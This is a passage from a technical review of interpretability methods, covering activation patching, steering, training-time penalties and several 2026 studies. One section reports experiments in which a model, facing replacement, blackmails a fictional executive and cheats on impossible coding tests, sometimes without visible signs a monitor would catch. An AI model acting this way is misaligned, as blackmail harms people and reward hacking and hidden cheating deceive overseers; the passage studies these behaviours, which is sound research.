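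Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a network that copies its input, x, to its output to show what can go wrong with patching. The network's three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and their weights in the output are 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first doesn't affect the output, and the second could but is always zero.

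Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction that weights the first two units equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction appears to carry the input, but the patch used the difference in the first unit to switch on the second, a route the network never uses.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, using the prompts about Mary and John. They patched between prompts that mention the two names in opposite orders, which should make the model prefer the wrong name. To produce this change, they trained one direction in an MLP layer that earlier researchers had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream. They measured the share of the correct name's lead that the patch removed. A share above 100% means that the wrong name moves ahead on average.

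| Patched value | Lead removed | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part that later layers can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the researchers removed the part that the layer's output weights ignore. They take this as evidence of an illusion. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in a similar check.

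Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the check also rejects sound explanations. They apply it to the third unit of the small network, which does carry the input. Patching along the part of that unit's direction that affects the output gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit would count as an illusion too.

That figure depends on leaving the remaining part of the direction at its reduced length of 0.45. When that part is rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the output is 5 and the third unit passes. But the illusory direction also passes, because the network's output depends on only one direction in the hidden units, so this small network can't be used to test whether the check works.

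Wu and colleagues also object that activations in real models naturally vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a direction that includes some of this variation isn't necessarily an illusion. They regard a 4.2% success rate as a failure to find any structure, given that GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the prompts right. Makelov and colleagues argue that halving the lead matters even if the answer rarely changes, since several components usually contribute to it.

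The −8% is the most informative figure for a claim of mediation. When the whole MLP layer is set to the value it naturally takes on the other prompt, the correct name loses none of its lead. The layer might contain two signals that cancel out, which Makelov and colleagues consider possible but unlikely. Either way, the layer's natural response to the changed prompt doesn't push the model towards the wrong name. A researcher who finds that a single direction mediates a failure should therefore also patch the whole component that contains it.

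Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is approximately equivalent to a ROME-style edit. An edit could therefore work by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which may explain why Hase and colleagues found that editing succeeds in layers where tracing does not locate the fact.

### Steering as a dose–response test

Steering adds a chosen multiple of a direction to the activations, **h**′ = **h** + α**v**. The researcher sets α, so the test can cover a series of positive and negative doses. By contrast, an ablation's dose varies with the input, under the dose law described earlier.

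Testing both signs helps separate a specific effect from general damage. Damage usually increases errors with either sign. If the direction controls the failure, one sign should raise the failure rate and the other should lower it. Half the difference between the failure rates at +α and −α measures the effect that depends on sign. Their average minus the unsteered failure rate measures the effect common to both signs, including damage. If the failure rate starts near 0% or 100%, only one sign can have a visible effect, so the test needs inputs with intermediate failure rates.

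Small doses matter most, because they show whether the failure rate responds to changes that occur naturally. The researcher records the projection on ordinary inputs, including successes and failures, and picks doses that keep it within the observed range. Many studies instead express the dose as a fraction of the activation's length, which can make a large change look small. If the activation has a length of 100 and its projection normally lies between 8 and 12, a dose of 12% moves the projection by 12, three times the width of that range. Even a small dose can push an input out of range if its projection is already high, so it may be better to set the projection to a chosen value than to add the same amount to every input.

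Even a smooth, two-sided response within the natural range shows only that the direction *can* change the failures. Natural variation along the direction may still cause none of them. For example, if raising the projection by one unit adds 3 points to the error rate, and irrelevant text raises the projection by 2 units, the direction should mediate about 6 of the 30 points that the text adds to the error rate. This assumes that the response is linear and doesn't depend on the text. If the text leaves the projection unchanged, the direction mediates none of the harm, even if steering along it changes the error rate. The researcher can check the 6-point prediction by restoring the clean projection in distracted runs, which should lower the error rate by about that amount.

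### The best layer to read and the best layer to steer

Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe reads the property most accurately. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested this practice using emotion directions in three models that accept text, audio and images. They trained probes at every layer, steered one layer at a time while the model wrote text, and had a separate classifier score the emotion in that text.

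| Model | Layers | Best to read | Best to steer | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

In every model, the best layer for steering was at least seven layers away from the best layer for reading. This met one of the two criteria the researchers had set in advance, either of which would count as a dissociation. The results did not meet the other criterion, a correlation below 0.30 between probe accuracy and steering effect across Qwen's layers. Layers that are easier to read tend to be easier to steer, so probe accuracy is a rough guide to where to steer, but it can miss the best layer.

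The 26-fold gap that Wang and colleagues report compares steering four layers at once with steering one. In Qwen, steering the four layers raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.549. Steering only layer 27 raised it by 0.021, no more than a random direction did, and steering only layer 18 raised it by 0.152. A fair comparison, between the two single layers, gives a gap of about sevenfold. Even that is imprecise, because with 30 prompts both single-layer confidence intervals include zero. A larger sweep supports the basic pattern, with the effect on joy peaking at layer 18 and falling close to zero in the last few layers.

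One explanation is that the next word is already fixed by the time the last layers run. In Qwen, words for the target emotion first entered the 50 most probable tokens at layer 23, after the best layers for steering. The paper proposes steering the middle-to-late layers of any model, but three models are little evidence for such a general rule. In MiniCPM, steering four layers raised joy by only 0.022, with an interval that includes zero. A failed intervention at the layer where a quantity is most readable is therefore weak evidence against mediation by that quantity. Researchers should instead choose the layer by its effect on the discovery data.

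### How far a model can be steered

Steering along a direction that changes the failure rate may also damage other abilities. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) measured how much steering can change behaviour within a fixed limit on this damage. The study tested seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each direction was the average difference between activations for answers that show the behaviour and answers that don't.

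Raj first chose a layer by its effect on behaviour, then tried four positive and four negative doses there. A dose was acceptable if accuracy on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks fell by no more than 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, judged by the lower end of the confidence interval. Raj took the acceptable dose that changed the behaviour most and tested it on new questions without further adjustment. The four models, seven behaviours and two directions of change gave 56 combinations.

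| Permitted loss | Combinations with an acceptable dose | Passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 |

To pass, a dose had to change the behaviour in the intended direction and stay within the permitted loss of capability. Most failures at the 1-point limit were for loss of capability, but sampling error could explain many of them. With 1,500 questions, an intervention that corrects 2% of answers and makes another 2% wrong leaves accuracy unchanged, yet the lower end of the interval for the change is about −1 point. Raj acknowledges that the limit may reject harmless interventions.

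Across the 109 distinct settings selected, steering moved the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.4 percentage points on new questions. Raj compared this effect with those of random directions of the same length, directions computed from shuffled labels, and random directions that disturbed unrelated answers by the same amount. All three controls had average effects near zero.

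The limits protected only the benchmarks used to set them. At the 3-point limit, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.6% on average. Accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems fell by 10.2 points on average, although with 64 questions only 14 of the 56 drops were individually clear. A study of failures should therefore include capability tests that were not used to choose the dose.

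Raj also had the models write open-ended answers to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours, with doses from the 3-point limit. Another language model scored from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer showed the behaviour. Raj didn't check these scores against human ratings. The values in the last two columns come from applying the calculation for two-sided doses to the average scores.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up | Directional part | Common part |
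|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

Steering could both raise and lower sycophancy, but steering either way lowered refusal and raised hallucination. On a two-choice test of truthfulness, however, the same hallucination directions had worked as intended in seven of eight cases. A researcher who tested only upward steering on open-ended answers would have concluded that the direction increases hallucination, and missed that steering the opposite way increases it just as much.

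## Changing the quantity during training

Patching and steering change a value at one place in a trained network, but some internal quantities describe the network as a whole. Examples are the average selectivity of its units, the sharpness of the minimum that training reached, and the degree of superposition, which means storing more features than the network has dimensions. To test whether such a quantity affects failures, researchers train otherwise identical networks with the quantity raised or lowered and compare their error rates.

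The most direct way to push it is to add a penalty to the loss, the number that training minimises:

loss = task loss + λ × quantity

A positive λ lowers the quantity and a negative λ raises it. Training follows gradients, so this works only if the quantity changes smoothly with the weights. Otherwise researchers have to change the quantity indirectly, for example by altering the training data or the width of a layer.

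In both cases the researcher sets the lever and the quantity changes in response. The lever then serves as what economists and epidemiologists call an instrumental variable, something that changes the suspected cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. This condition is hard to guarantee in practice, but if it holds, dividing the change in the outcome by the change in the quantity estimates the quantity's effect.

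### Class selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied image classifiers, in which some units respond much more strongly to one class of image than to the rest. They defined a unit's selectivity as

selectivity = (highest class average − average over the other classes) / (sum of the two)

A unit whose activation averages 3 on pictures of dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 2/4, or 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

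Morcos and colleagues first measured how much networks rely on individual units by removing units in random order and recording how quickly accuracy fell. Among 192 networks trained with various settings on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, those that withstood the removals better were more accurate on new images (rank correlation 0.914). Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, made networks more robust to removals and their units less selective. They suggested that highly selective units might harm performance.

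The evidence for this was indirect. The paper didn't correlate average selectivity with accuracy across networks, and batch normalisation changes many things besides selectivity. Ablating single units gave mixed results. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity hardly predicted the damage from removing it (the correlation was 0.095). In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, but this came mostly from the early layers, and later layers showed no relationship.

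Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore put selectivity into the loss:

loss = cross-entropy − α × average selectivity

Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classification. A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α promotes it. They averaged selectivity over the units in each layer and then over layers, so that layers with many units wouldn't dominate. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective in any classifier. For each value of α, they trained 20 networks with different random seeds.

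They set out three possible results of lowering selectivity:

- Accuracy rises, which would mean that selectivity harms generalisation.
- Accuracy falls, which would mean that networks need selectivity to represent the classes well.
- Accuracy stays the same, which would mean that selectivity is a by-product or irrelevant.

| Network and data | Usual selectivity | Result of lowering it |
|---|---|---|
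| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | Accuracy rises from 51.6% to 53.6% at a selectivity of 0.22, is back near its starting level at 0.12, and declines further below 0.10 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | No effect after a reduction of about 2.5 times, a first significant drop at 0.07, and a loss of about 2% close to zero |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Higher than in ResNet20 | A small but significant drop even with a weak penalty, 0.5% after a fivefold reduction and about 1% after a tenfold one |

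Each of the three results therefore occurred in at least one network. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that ResNet20 learns more than three times the selectivity it needs for its best accuracy. But accuracy had already dropped significantly (p = 0.03) when selectivity was reduced by a factor of just over three, so the data support a factor of about 2.5. All three networks could lose most of their selectivity with little loss of accuracy.

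Raising selectivity was much more harmful. Even the smallest positive α tested lowered ResNet18's accuracy significantly, and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25%. Leavitt and Morcos report that further analyses ruled out units that stopped responding altogether as a cause of this damage, although such units became more common in ResNet20 as the penalty grew. They also found that most units still responded to at least 80% of inputs at a penalty strong enough to reduce accuracy, so the high selectivity didn't come from units being silent most of the time.

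A network could also satisfy the penalty by moving selectivity from single units to combinations of units. As a manipulation check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combinations with the highest selectivity. The maximum they found fell as the penalty grew stronger, though it hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers. They also compared the networks' representations using a measure unaffected by rotation. At every penalty strength except the weakest, penalised ResNet18s differed more from ordinary ones than from each other, so the penalty had done more than rotate the representation.

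### Ablation and retraining answer different questions

Ablating a selective unit shows whether a trained network uses it. The rest of the network developed with that unit present, so removing it may cause damage even if the network could have learned to do without it. To find out whether a network needs to develop selectivity, it can be trained with a penalty on selectivity.

Suppose that ten units in a classifier respond only to dogs. Removing one changes nothing because nine remain, but removing all ten ruins the recognition of dogs. Selectivity might therefore seem irrelevant after the first test and essential after the second. A network trained under a penalty on selectivity might also recognise dogs just as well, using a combination of units that each respond to many classes. All three results are compatible. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a similar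 contrast in published work, where removing single units suggested that selectivity was unimportant and removing several together suggested that it was mildly beneficial.

The two methods therefore suit different purposes, because repairing an existing model requires knowing what that model uses, while planning the next training run requires knowing which properties to encourage. Even if networks can work without selectivity, selective units may still contribute to an ordinary network's errors.

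According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), selectivity is important for learning during the first epochs (passes through the training data). Leavitt and Morcos mostly applied a constant penalty throughout training, so their results can't separate an early benefit of selectivity from a later harm.

The effect also depends on which failures the researcher counts, and a single accuracy figure would hide opposite effects on different failures. The 2023 paper describes a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos in which raising selectivity made networks more robust to adversarial attacks, while lowering it made them more robust to naturalistic perturbations.

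### Superposition and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a network err. One hypothesis is that superposition makes such changes possible. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, their directions can't all be perpendicular, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. If feature i has activation aᵢ and a direction **v**ᵢ of length 1, then projecting the network's internal state onto **v**ⱼ gives

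aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(**v**ᵢ·**v**ⱼ) over all other features i

The second part is interference. Interference stays small on ordinary inputs because most features are inactive, but an attacker can make it large by changing many features at once. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.2 with each of 99 others. Shifting one of those others by 0.05 raises the first feature's reading by 0.01, and shifting all 99 raises it by 0.99. The combined change has a length of about 0.5, and a change of that length to the first feature alone would raise its reading by only about 0.5.

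Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the hypothesis in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied superposition by changing feature sparsity, the probability that a feature is zero in a given input. Features that are rarely active together can share dimensions with little interference, so higher sparsity leads to more superposition. They trained 30 networks in which the probability of a feature being active ranged from 1.0 down to 0.1, and attacked each with perturbations 10% as long as the average input. They measured failure by reconstruction error.

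Vulnerability rose with superposition, and under one type of attack the two correlated at about 0.99. The one clear exception was a dip in vulnerability when the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as the number per dimension.

Sparsity also changes how many features are active, from all 100 in every input at one end of the range to only about ten at the other. The networks therefore differ in their inputs as well as in their superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the experiment underestimate the effect of superposition. With fewer active features, fewer of the network's output units respond to small changes in the input, which should make attacks harder. The argument is plausible, but they don't measure the size of this bias. Testing all 30 networks on the same inputs would help, although the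 networks would still have learned from different data.

As a cross-check, Gorton and Lewis also used adversarial training, which mixes attacked inputs into the training data. At a given sparsity, it lowered both superposition and vulnerability. They argue that this changes superposition independently of the data distribution. But adversarial training targets vulnerability directly, so it could lower both even if superposition had no effect on vulnerability. Their results suggest that it does reduce vulnerability in some way other than through superposition, since the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict.

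Gorton and Lewis could not set the amount of superposition in a realistic network, so they compared versions of ResNet18 with different amounts of adversarial training. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions better, which they took as a sign of less superposition. This suggests that adversarial training affects superposition, but a claim that superposition mediates vulnerability requires evidence that superposition affects vulnerability.

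In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) varied the width of a layer to change how much features interfere. In their synthetic task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the network has to pick the class with the most. All the information passes through a bottleneck layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because a formula defines the correct answer, they could recompute it after each attack and count only attacks that changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

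When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example. The table shows accuracy under attack as the number of classes per dimension rises.

| Bottleneck | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

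Within each row, the bottleneck stays the same size while the number of classes rises, which could make the task harder for other reasons. Across rows, a network with 10 classes and a five-dimensional bottleneck kept 87.2% accuracy under attack, while one with 6 classes and a two-dimensional bottleneck kept 31.0%. The number of classes alone can't explain that difference, although the wider bottleneck also gives the network more capacity.

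Another test used a network trained to keep one class's direction perpendicular to all the others. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs. This is useful evidence because it compares classes within the same network. The attacks also had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the best perturbation predicted from the feature directions. This result is less informative because the network is linear and the attacks follow its gradient, so the two should match with or without superposition.

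Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but say they haven't shown that it is necessary. In their toy networks, adding superposition created adversarial examples where there had been none. Other networks may be vulnerable for different reasons, since an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation. The result doesn't show how much of a realistic network's vulnerability is mediated by superposition.

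Their experiments with vision transformers, which classify images, illustrate the difference. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they narrowed a bottleneck before the final layer from 10 dimensions to 2. The average overlap between class directions rose from 0.12 to 0.61, and the overlaps predicted much better which classes an attack would push up or down. Accuracy under attack fell only from 13.8% to 11.5%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 89.1% to 57.6%.

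Stevinson and colleagues interpret the nearly constant accuracy under attack as evidence that vulnerability isn't just a result of lower capacity. The same result also weakens the claim that superposition drives the failure rate in these models, because varying the bottleneck width changed the form of the attacks without clearly making them more successful. If every image classified correctly under attack was also classified correctly without it, the attacks overturned about 85% of correct answers with the wide bottleneck and 80% with the narrow one. Accuracy under attack was low at every width, so a floor effect may have hidden a difference, and a weaker attack would leave more room to see one.

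### Sharpness

Sharpness describes how much a network's loss rises when its weights change slightly. Many researchers have proposed that networks at flat minima, where the loss rises slowly, generalise better. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed that the usual measures of sharpness have a basic flaw. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so in a network that uses them, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number doesn't change any output. But this rescaling can make the minimum arbitrarily sharp by these measures.

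For example, suppose a network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, has to output 1 for an input of 1, and its loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same function and zero loss. At both points, the largest curvature of the loss is 2(w₁² + w₂²), which is 4 for the first pair and about 200 for the second.

Rescaling therefore changes this kind of sharpness without changing any of the network's errors. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that minimises the loss after the worst small change to the weights, and it often improves accuracy on new data. If a researcher rescaled a SAM-trained ReLU network until it was as sharp as an ordinary one, the improvement would remain. Sharpness measured this way can't be what causes the improvement, even though penalising it during training often makes the network more accurate.

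Adaptive sharpness scales each change to the size of the weight, so rescaling the weights doesn't affect it. But Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, found that its correlation with test error was close to zero or negative among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet. Across their experiments, it correlated more strongly with training settings such as the learning rate than with generalisation. These potential confounders could hide a real effect, so the weak correlation doesn't show whether lowering adaptive sharpness reduces errors.

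The most recent large re-examination is more favourable. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paired each of four measures of sharpness with each of four measures of complexity, such as the size of the weights. They counted how often a model that was both less sharp and less complex than another generalised worse. Suitable pairs explained generalisation well in many settings, especially when they measured sharpness over larger changes to the weights, but some settings remained unexplained. Because the best pairs were picked from sixteen, they need testing on new models. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that for GPT-2 trained with AdamW, a standard optimiser, classical sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap between training and test loss.

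Cheng and colleagues also expect a quantity that explains generalisation to make a good penalty, but they note that a penalty can work in particular settings even if the quantity explains little of the differences between trained models.

### What retraining can't hold constant

The penalty may affect errors without acting through the quantity. Any constraint on training limits how closely a network can fit its training data, which by itself may improve accuracy on new data. If Leavitt and Morcos's penalty acted only through selectivity, each 0.1 reduction in selectivity between 0.35 and 0.22 added about 1.6 points to ResNet18's accuracy. If it also acted as a general constraint, some of that gain is unrelated to selectivity. A matched control would apply a penalty of similar strength to an unrelated property. Researchers can also bring the quantity to the same value by two different methods.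 If the quantity is responsible, accuracy should be similar under both.

A penalised network may also learn a different solution. The comparison that showed ResNet18 hadn't simply rotated its selectivity also found other changes in its representations. Measuring a natural indirect effect requires changing the quantity without changing the rest of the network, which retraining can't do. If the penalised networks make fewer errors, the training method caused the improvement, but selectivity may have played no part in the original network's errors.

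Finally, the sample size is the number of training runs, each with its own random seed. Testing a network on 10,000 images measures its accuracy precisely but doesn't show how much accuracy would vary if the researcher trained it again with a different seed. With five seeds per condition, a difference between two conditions has to exceed about 1.5 standard deviations between seeds to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.64 for 20 seeds. When Stevinson and colleagues compared attacks with their theory, they treated each seed as one observation by averaging over all the attacks on each network and then testing across five seeds. Adding seeds doesn't show whether a result holds for other architectures or datasets, and the three networks that Leavitt and Morcos tested each responded differently to lower selectivity.

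## Studies that ran both kinds of test on the same quantity

Correlations are usually easier to measure than causal effects, so it would be useful to know when a correlation predicts the result of an intervention. Several papers from 2026 measured both for the same quantity. In some, the two results agree. In others, a probe can decode a property from the activations, but editing that property there hardly changes the model's behaviour.

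### Emotion vectors and preferences

The two kinds of test agreed most closely in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers worked at Anthropic and studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the company's own models. They had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the residual stream over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions of variation in emotionally neutral text because these had confounded some of the readings.

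The outcome was the model's preference among 64 activities rather than a failure. The model chose between every pair of activities, in both orders, and the researchers converted the 4,032 choices into Elo ratings, a chess system in which a player's rating depends on whom they beat. Being trusted with something important to someone was rated 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings was rated 583. For each emotion, the researchers correlated the vector's activation on the words describing an activity with that activity's rating. The correlation was 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile".

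To test for a causal effect, they steered with 35 of the vectors, one at a time, adding each to the words describing half of the activities and leaving the other half alone. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. General damage can't explain these results, because vectors of equal strength had opposite effects. Across the 35 vectors, a vector's correlation with preference predicted its steering effect (r = 0.85).

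The 95% interval around that figure would run from 0.72 to 0.92 if the 35 vectors were independent. But many emotion vectors resemble each other, and they vary mainly in how pleasant the emotion is. The researchers also chose the 35 to include both positive and negative correlations with preference. Much of the agreement may therefore come from a single contrast between pleasant and unpleasant emotions.

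The two measurements could agree even if emotions played no part. Suppose that preference depends only on a direction **g**, which represents how harmless an activity is, and that activations vary equally in all directions. A vector whose cosine similarity with **g** is 0.7 will then have a correlation of 0.7 with preference, and steering with it will raise preference 0.7 times as much as steering with **g**. If the similarity is −0.7, both numbers become negative. Plotting steering effect against correlation would put every vector on the same straight line, even though each affects preference only through its overlap with **g**. To test this explanation, researchers could remove the part of each vector that separates harmful from harmless activities and steer with what remains.

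Sofroniew and colleagues also steered at half the average length of the residual stream, in several middle layers at once, which may be much larger than the natural differences between activities. The experiment is good evidence that the vectors can change preferences, but to show that they mediate preferences, researchers would have to equalise the vectors' activations across activities and find that the 1,882-point gap between the two activities above shrinks.

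### Blackmail and reward hacking

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes two experiments on failures. In the first, the model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The "desperate" vector becomes active when the model reads other people's desperate emails, and again when the model reasons about how little time it has left and decides to blackmail the executive. The vector's activity returns to normal when the model goes back to ordinary emails.

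This pattern could mean that desperation leads to blackmail, or that the urgency of the situation raises both. The researchers therefore steered an early, unreleased version of the model. It chose blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios, whereas the released version rarely does. Steering with "desperate" raised the early version's rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it.

The measured effect of steering with "angry" depends on how failure is defined. Moderate steering increased blackmail, but with stronger steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company, giving up its leverage. Counting only blackmail attempts would therefore make stronger steering look less harmful than moderate steering.

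The second experiment was about reward hacking, in which a model passes the tests for a task without doing the task. The researchers set programming problems whose requirements no honest solution could meet. In one example they traced, the "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating and fell once its workaround passed the tests. Across a set of such tasks, steering towards "desperate" increased cheating and steering towards "calm" reduced it. Steering away from "calm" also increased cheating, and produced outbursts in capital letters. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but sometimes with no sign of emotion in the text, so a monitor that reads only the model's words could miss it.

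In both experiments, the observational evidence consists of traces from individual runs, not a correlation across many runs. Together with the steering results, it suggests that the vector could be a mediator. A direct test would take runs in which the model's situation raises the vector, lower it to its level during ordinary emails, and measure how far the 22% figure falls.

### A truth probe and its features

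Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, prompted Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when judging whether factual statements were true. A probe on layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Removing the probe's direction at that layer changed 18.1% of the model's answers, so the direction affected behaviour, but only to a limited extent. Later layers may restore some of the information, and the model may favour many answers too strongly for this one edit to change them.

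To find the features behind the effect, they next used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features and removed sets of 16, chosen in four ways. "Aligned" features have directions closest to the probe's. "Sensitive" features are those where a tiny change would most affect the answer, according to the model's gradients. "Shared" features rank highly on both lists. The fourth set came from a mask trained to reproduce the probe's reading from as few features as possible, a method that accounts for how active each feature is.

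| 16 features removed | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Mask | 17.6% | 40% |
| Shared | 12.1% | 5% |
| Aligned | 6.1% | 16% |
| Sensitive | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The shared features changed two thirds as many answers as the whole direction did. The model almost always still replied "True" or "False", so the changes don't come from incoherent output. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that features with a strong effect on the probe's reading tend to have a weak effect on behaviour. This holds when comparing the shared and aligned features, but the mask had the largest effect on both the reading and behaviour. Across the five sets, the two effects have a rank correlation of 0.70, although five sets are too few to establish a trend.

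The mask result also limits the claim in the paper's title. The mask was trained only on the probe and recorded activations, without any information about how features affect the answer, yet it found 16 features that changed almost as many answers as the whole direction. The aligned features were a poor choice because a feature can point in the right direction and still rarely be active.

Removing features can change a model's answers without making them more accurate. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Part of the imbalance arose because the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements. The removal changed 12.1% of the "True" answers and 4.4% of the "False" ones. Factual accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so about 74 of the 90 changes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The prompt had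 asked for wrong answers, so the edit made the model follow its instructions more often.

### The commit–abstain circuit

Some hallucinations occur because a model answers a question it should decline. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this failure in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The internal quantity is a margin, calculated as the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer minus the highest among tokens that begin a refusal such as "I don't know". The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811.

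The margin's sign matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases, so the margin is close to being the outcome itself. It is more informative to ask which components produce it. Nguyen and colleagues gave every attention head and MLP block a trainable setting between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on). They trained the settings jointly to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, with a penalty that pushed the settings either up or down. They classed components that stayed on despite pressure to switch off as commitment-promoting, and those that stayed off despite pressure to switch on as abstention-promoting. The two groups together made up between 2.0% and 11.8% of each model's components.

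The commitment-promoting components tend to come earlier in the network. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate because these components build up a tendency to answer, which later components often fail to reverse. Removing the early components made the models answer more often, though this explanation predicts that they would answer less often. The rate of switches from abstaining to answering was 31.7%, compared with 3.4% in the other direction. The removal also lowered the AUROC of the margin by 0.17, compared with 0.069 for random sets of the same size, so the components do matter for telling the two kinds of question apart.

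The selection method helps explain the surprising result. The dials depend on how much a component's contribution *differs* between answerable and unanswerable questions, so a component that pushes towards abstaining on both, but more strongly on unanswerable ones, could count as commitment-promoting. Removing it would then make the model answer more.

Amplifying the components by a factor of up to three had the expected effects. False commitment is the share of unanswerable questions that a model tries to answer, and false abstention is the share of answerable ones that it declines. The last column is the average of the two rates.

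| Components amplified | False commitment | False abstention | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% | 30.8% |
| Commitment-promoting | 41.8% | 21.0% | 31.4% |
| Abstention-promoting | 19.7% | 41.5% | 30.6% |

Amplification hardly changes the average error. It changes how willing the models are to answer, much as a different threshold on the margin would, but doesn't make them better at recognising which questions they can answer. Counting only false commitments would be misleading, because amplifying the abstention-promoting components removes a third of them.

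### Sign errors in mathematics

A model can carry out a long calculation correctly except for one wrong plus or minus sign. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) looked for the origin of such errors in five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. They studied 3,253 solutions, some with sign errors and some correct, in which the models computed determinants of 4 × 4 matrices or solved integrals by parts. The researchers fixed 29 predictions before scoring the held-out cases, and 23 were correct.

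They replayed each solution up to the sign in question and read every layer's residual stream as if the model had to write the next token from there. At each layer, they measured the written sign's lead, which is its logit minus the other sign's. The lead peaked in the last quarter of the network in 70–100% of the errors, depending on the model and task.

The researchers then found a direction that represents a minus sign and subtracted it in the late layers that contribute most to the sign. At the strongest dose, random directions of the same size changed 1 of 923 wrong minus signs. The table gives the results for determinants at that dose.

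| Model | Errors peaking late | Wrong minus signs changed | Correct minus signs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 72% | 39% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80% | 28% | 42% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 94% | 35% | 95% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 95% | 34% | 63% |
| Phi-4-14B | 97% | 3% | 1% |

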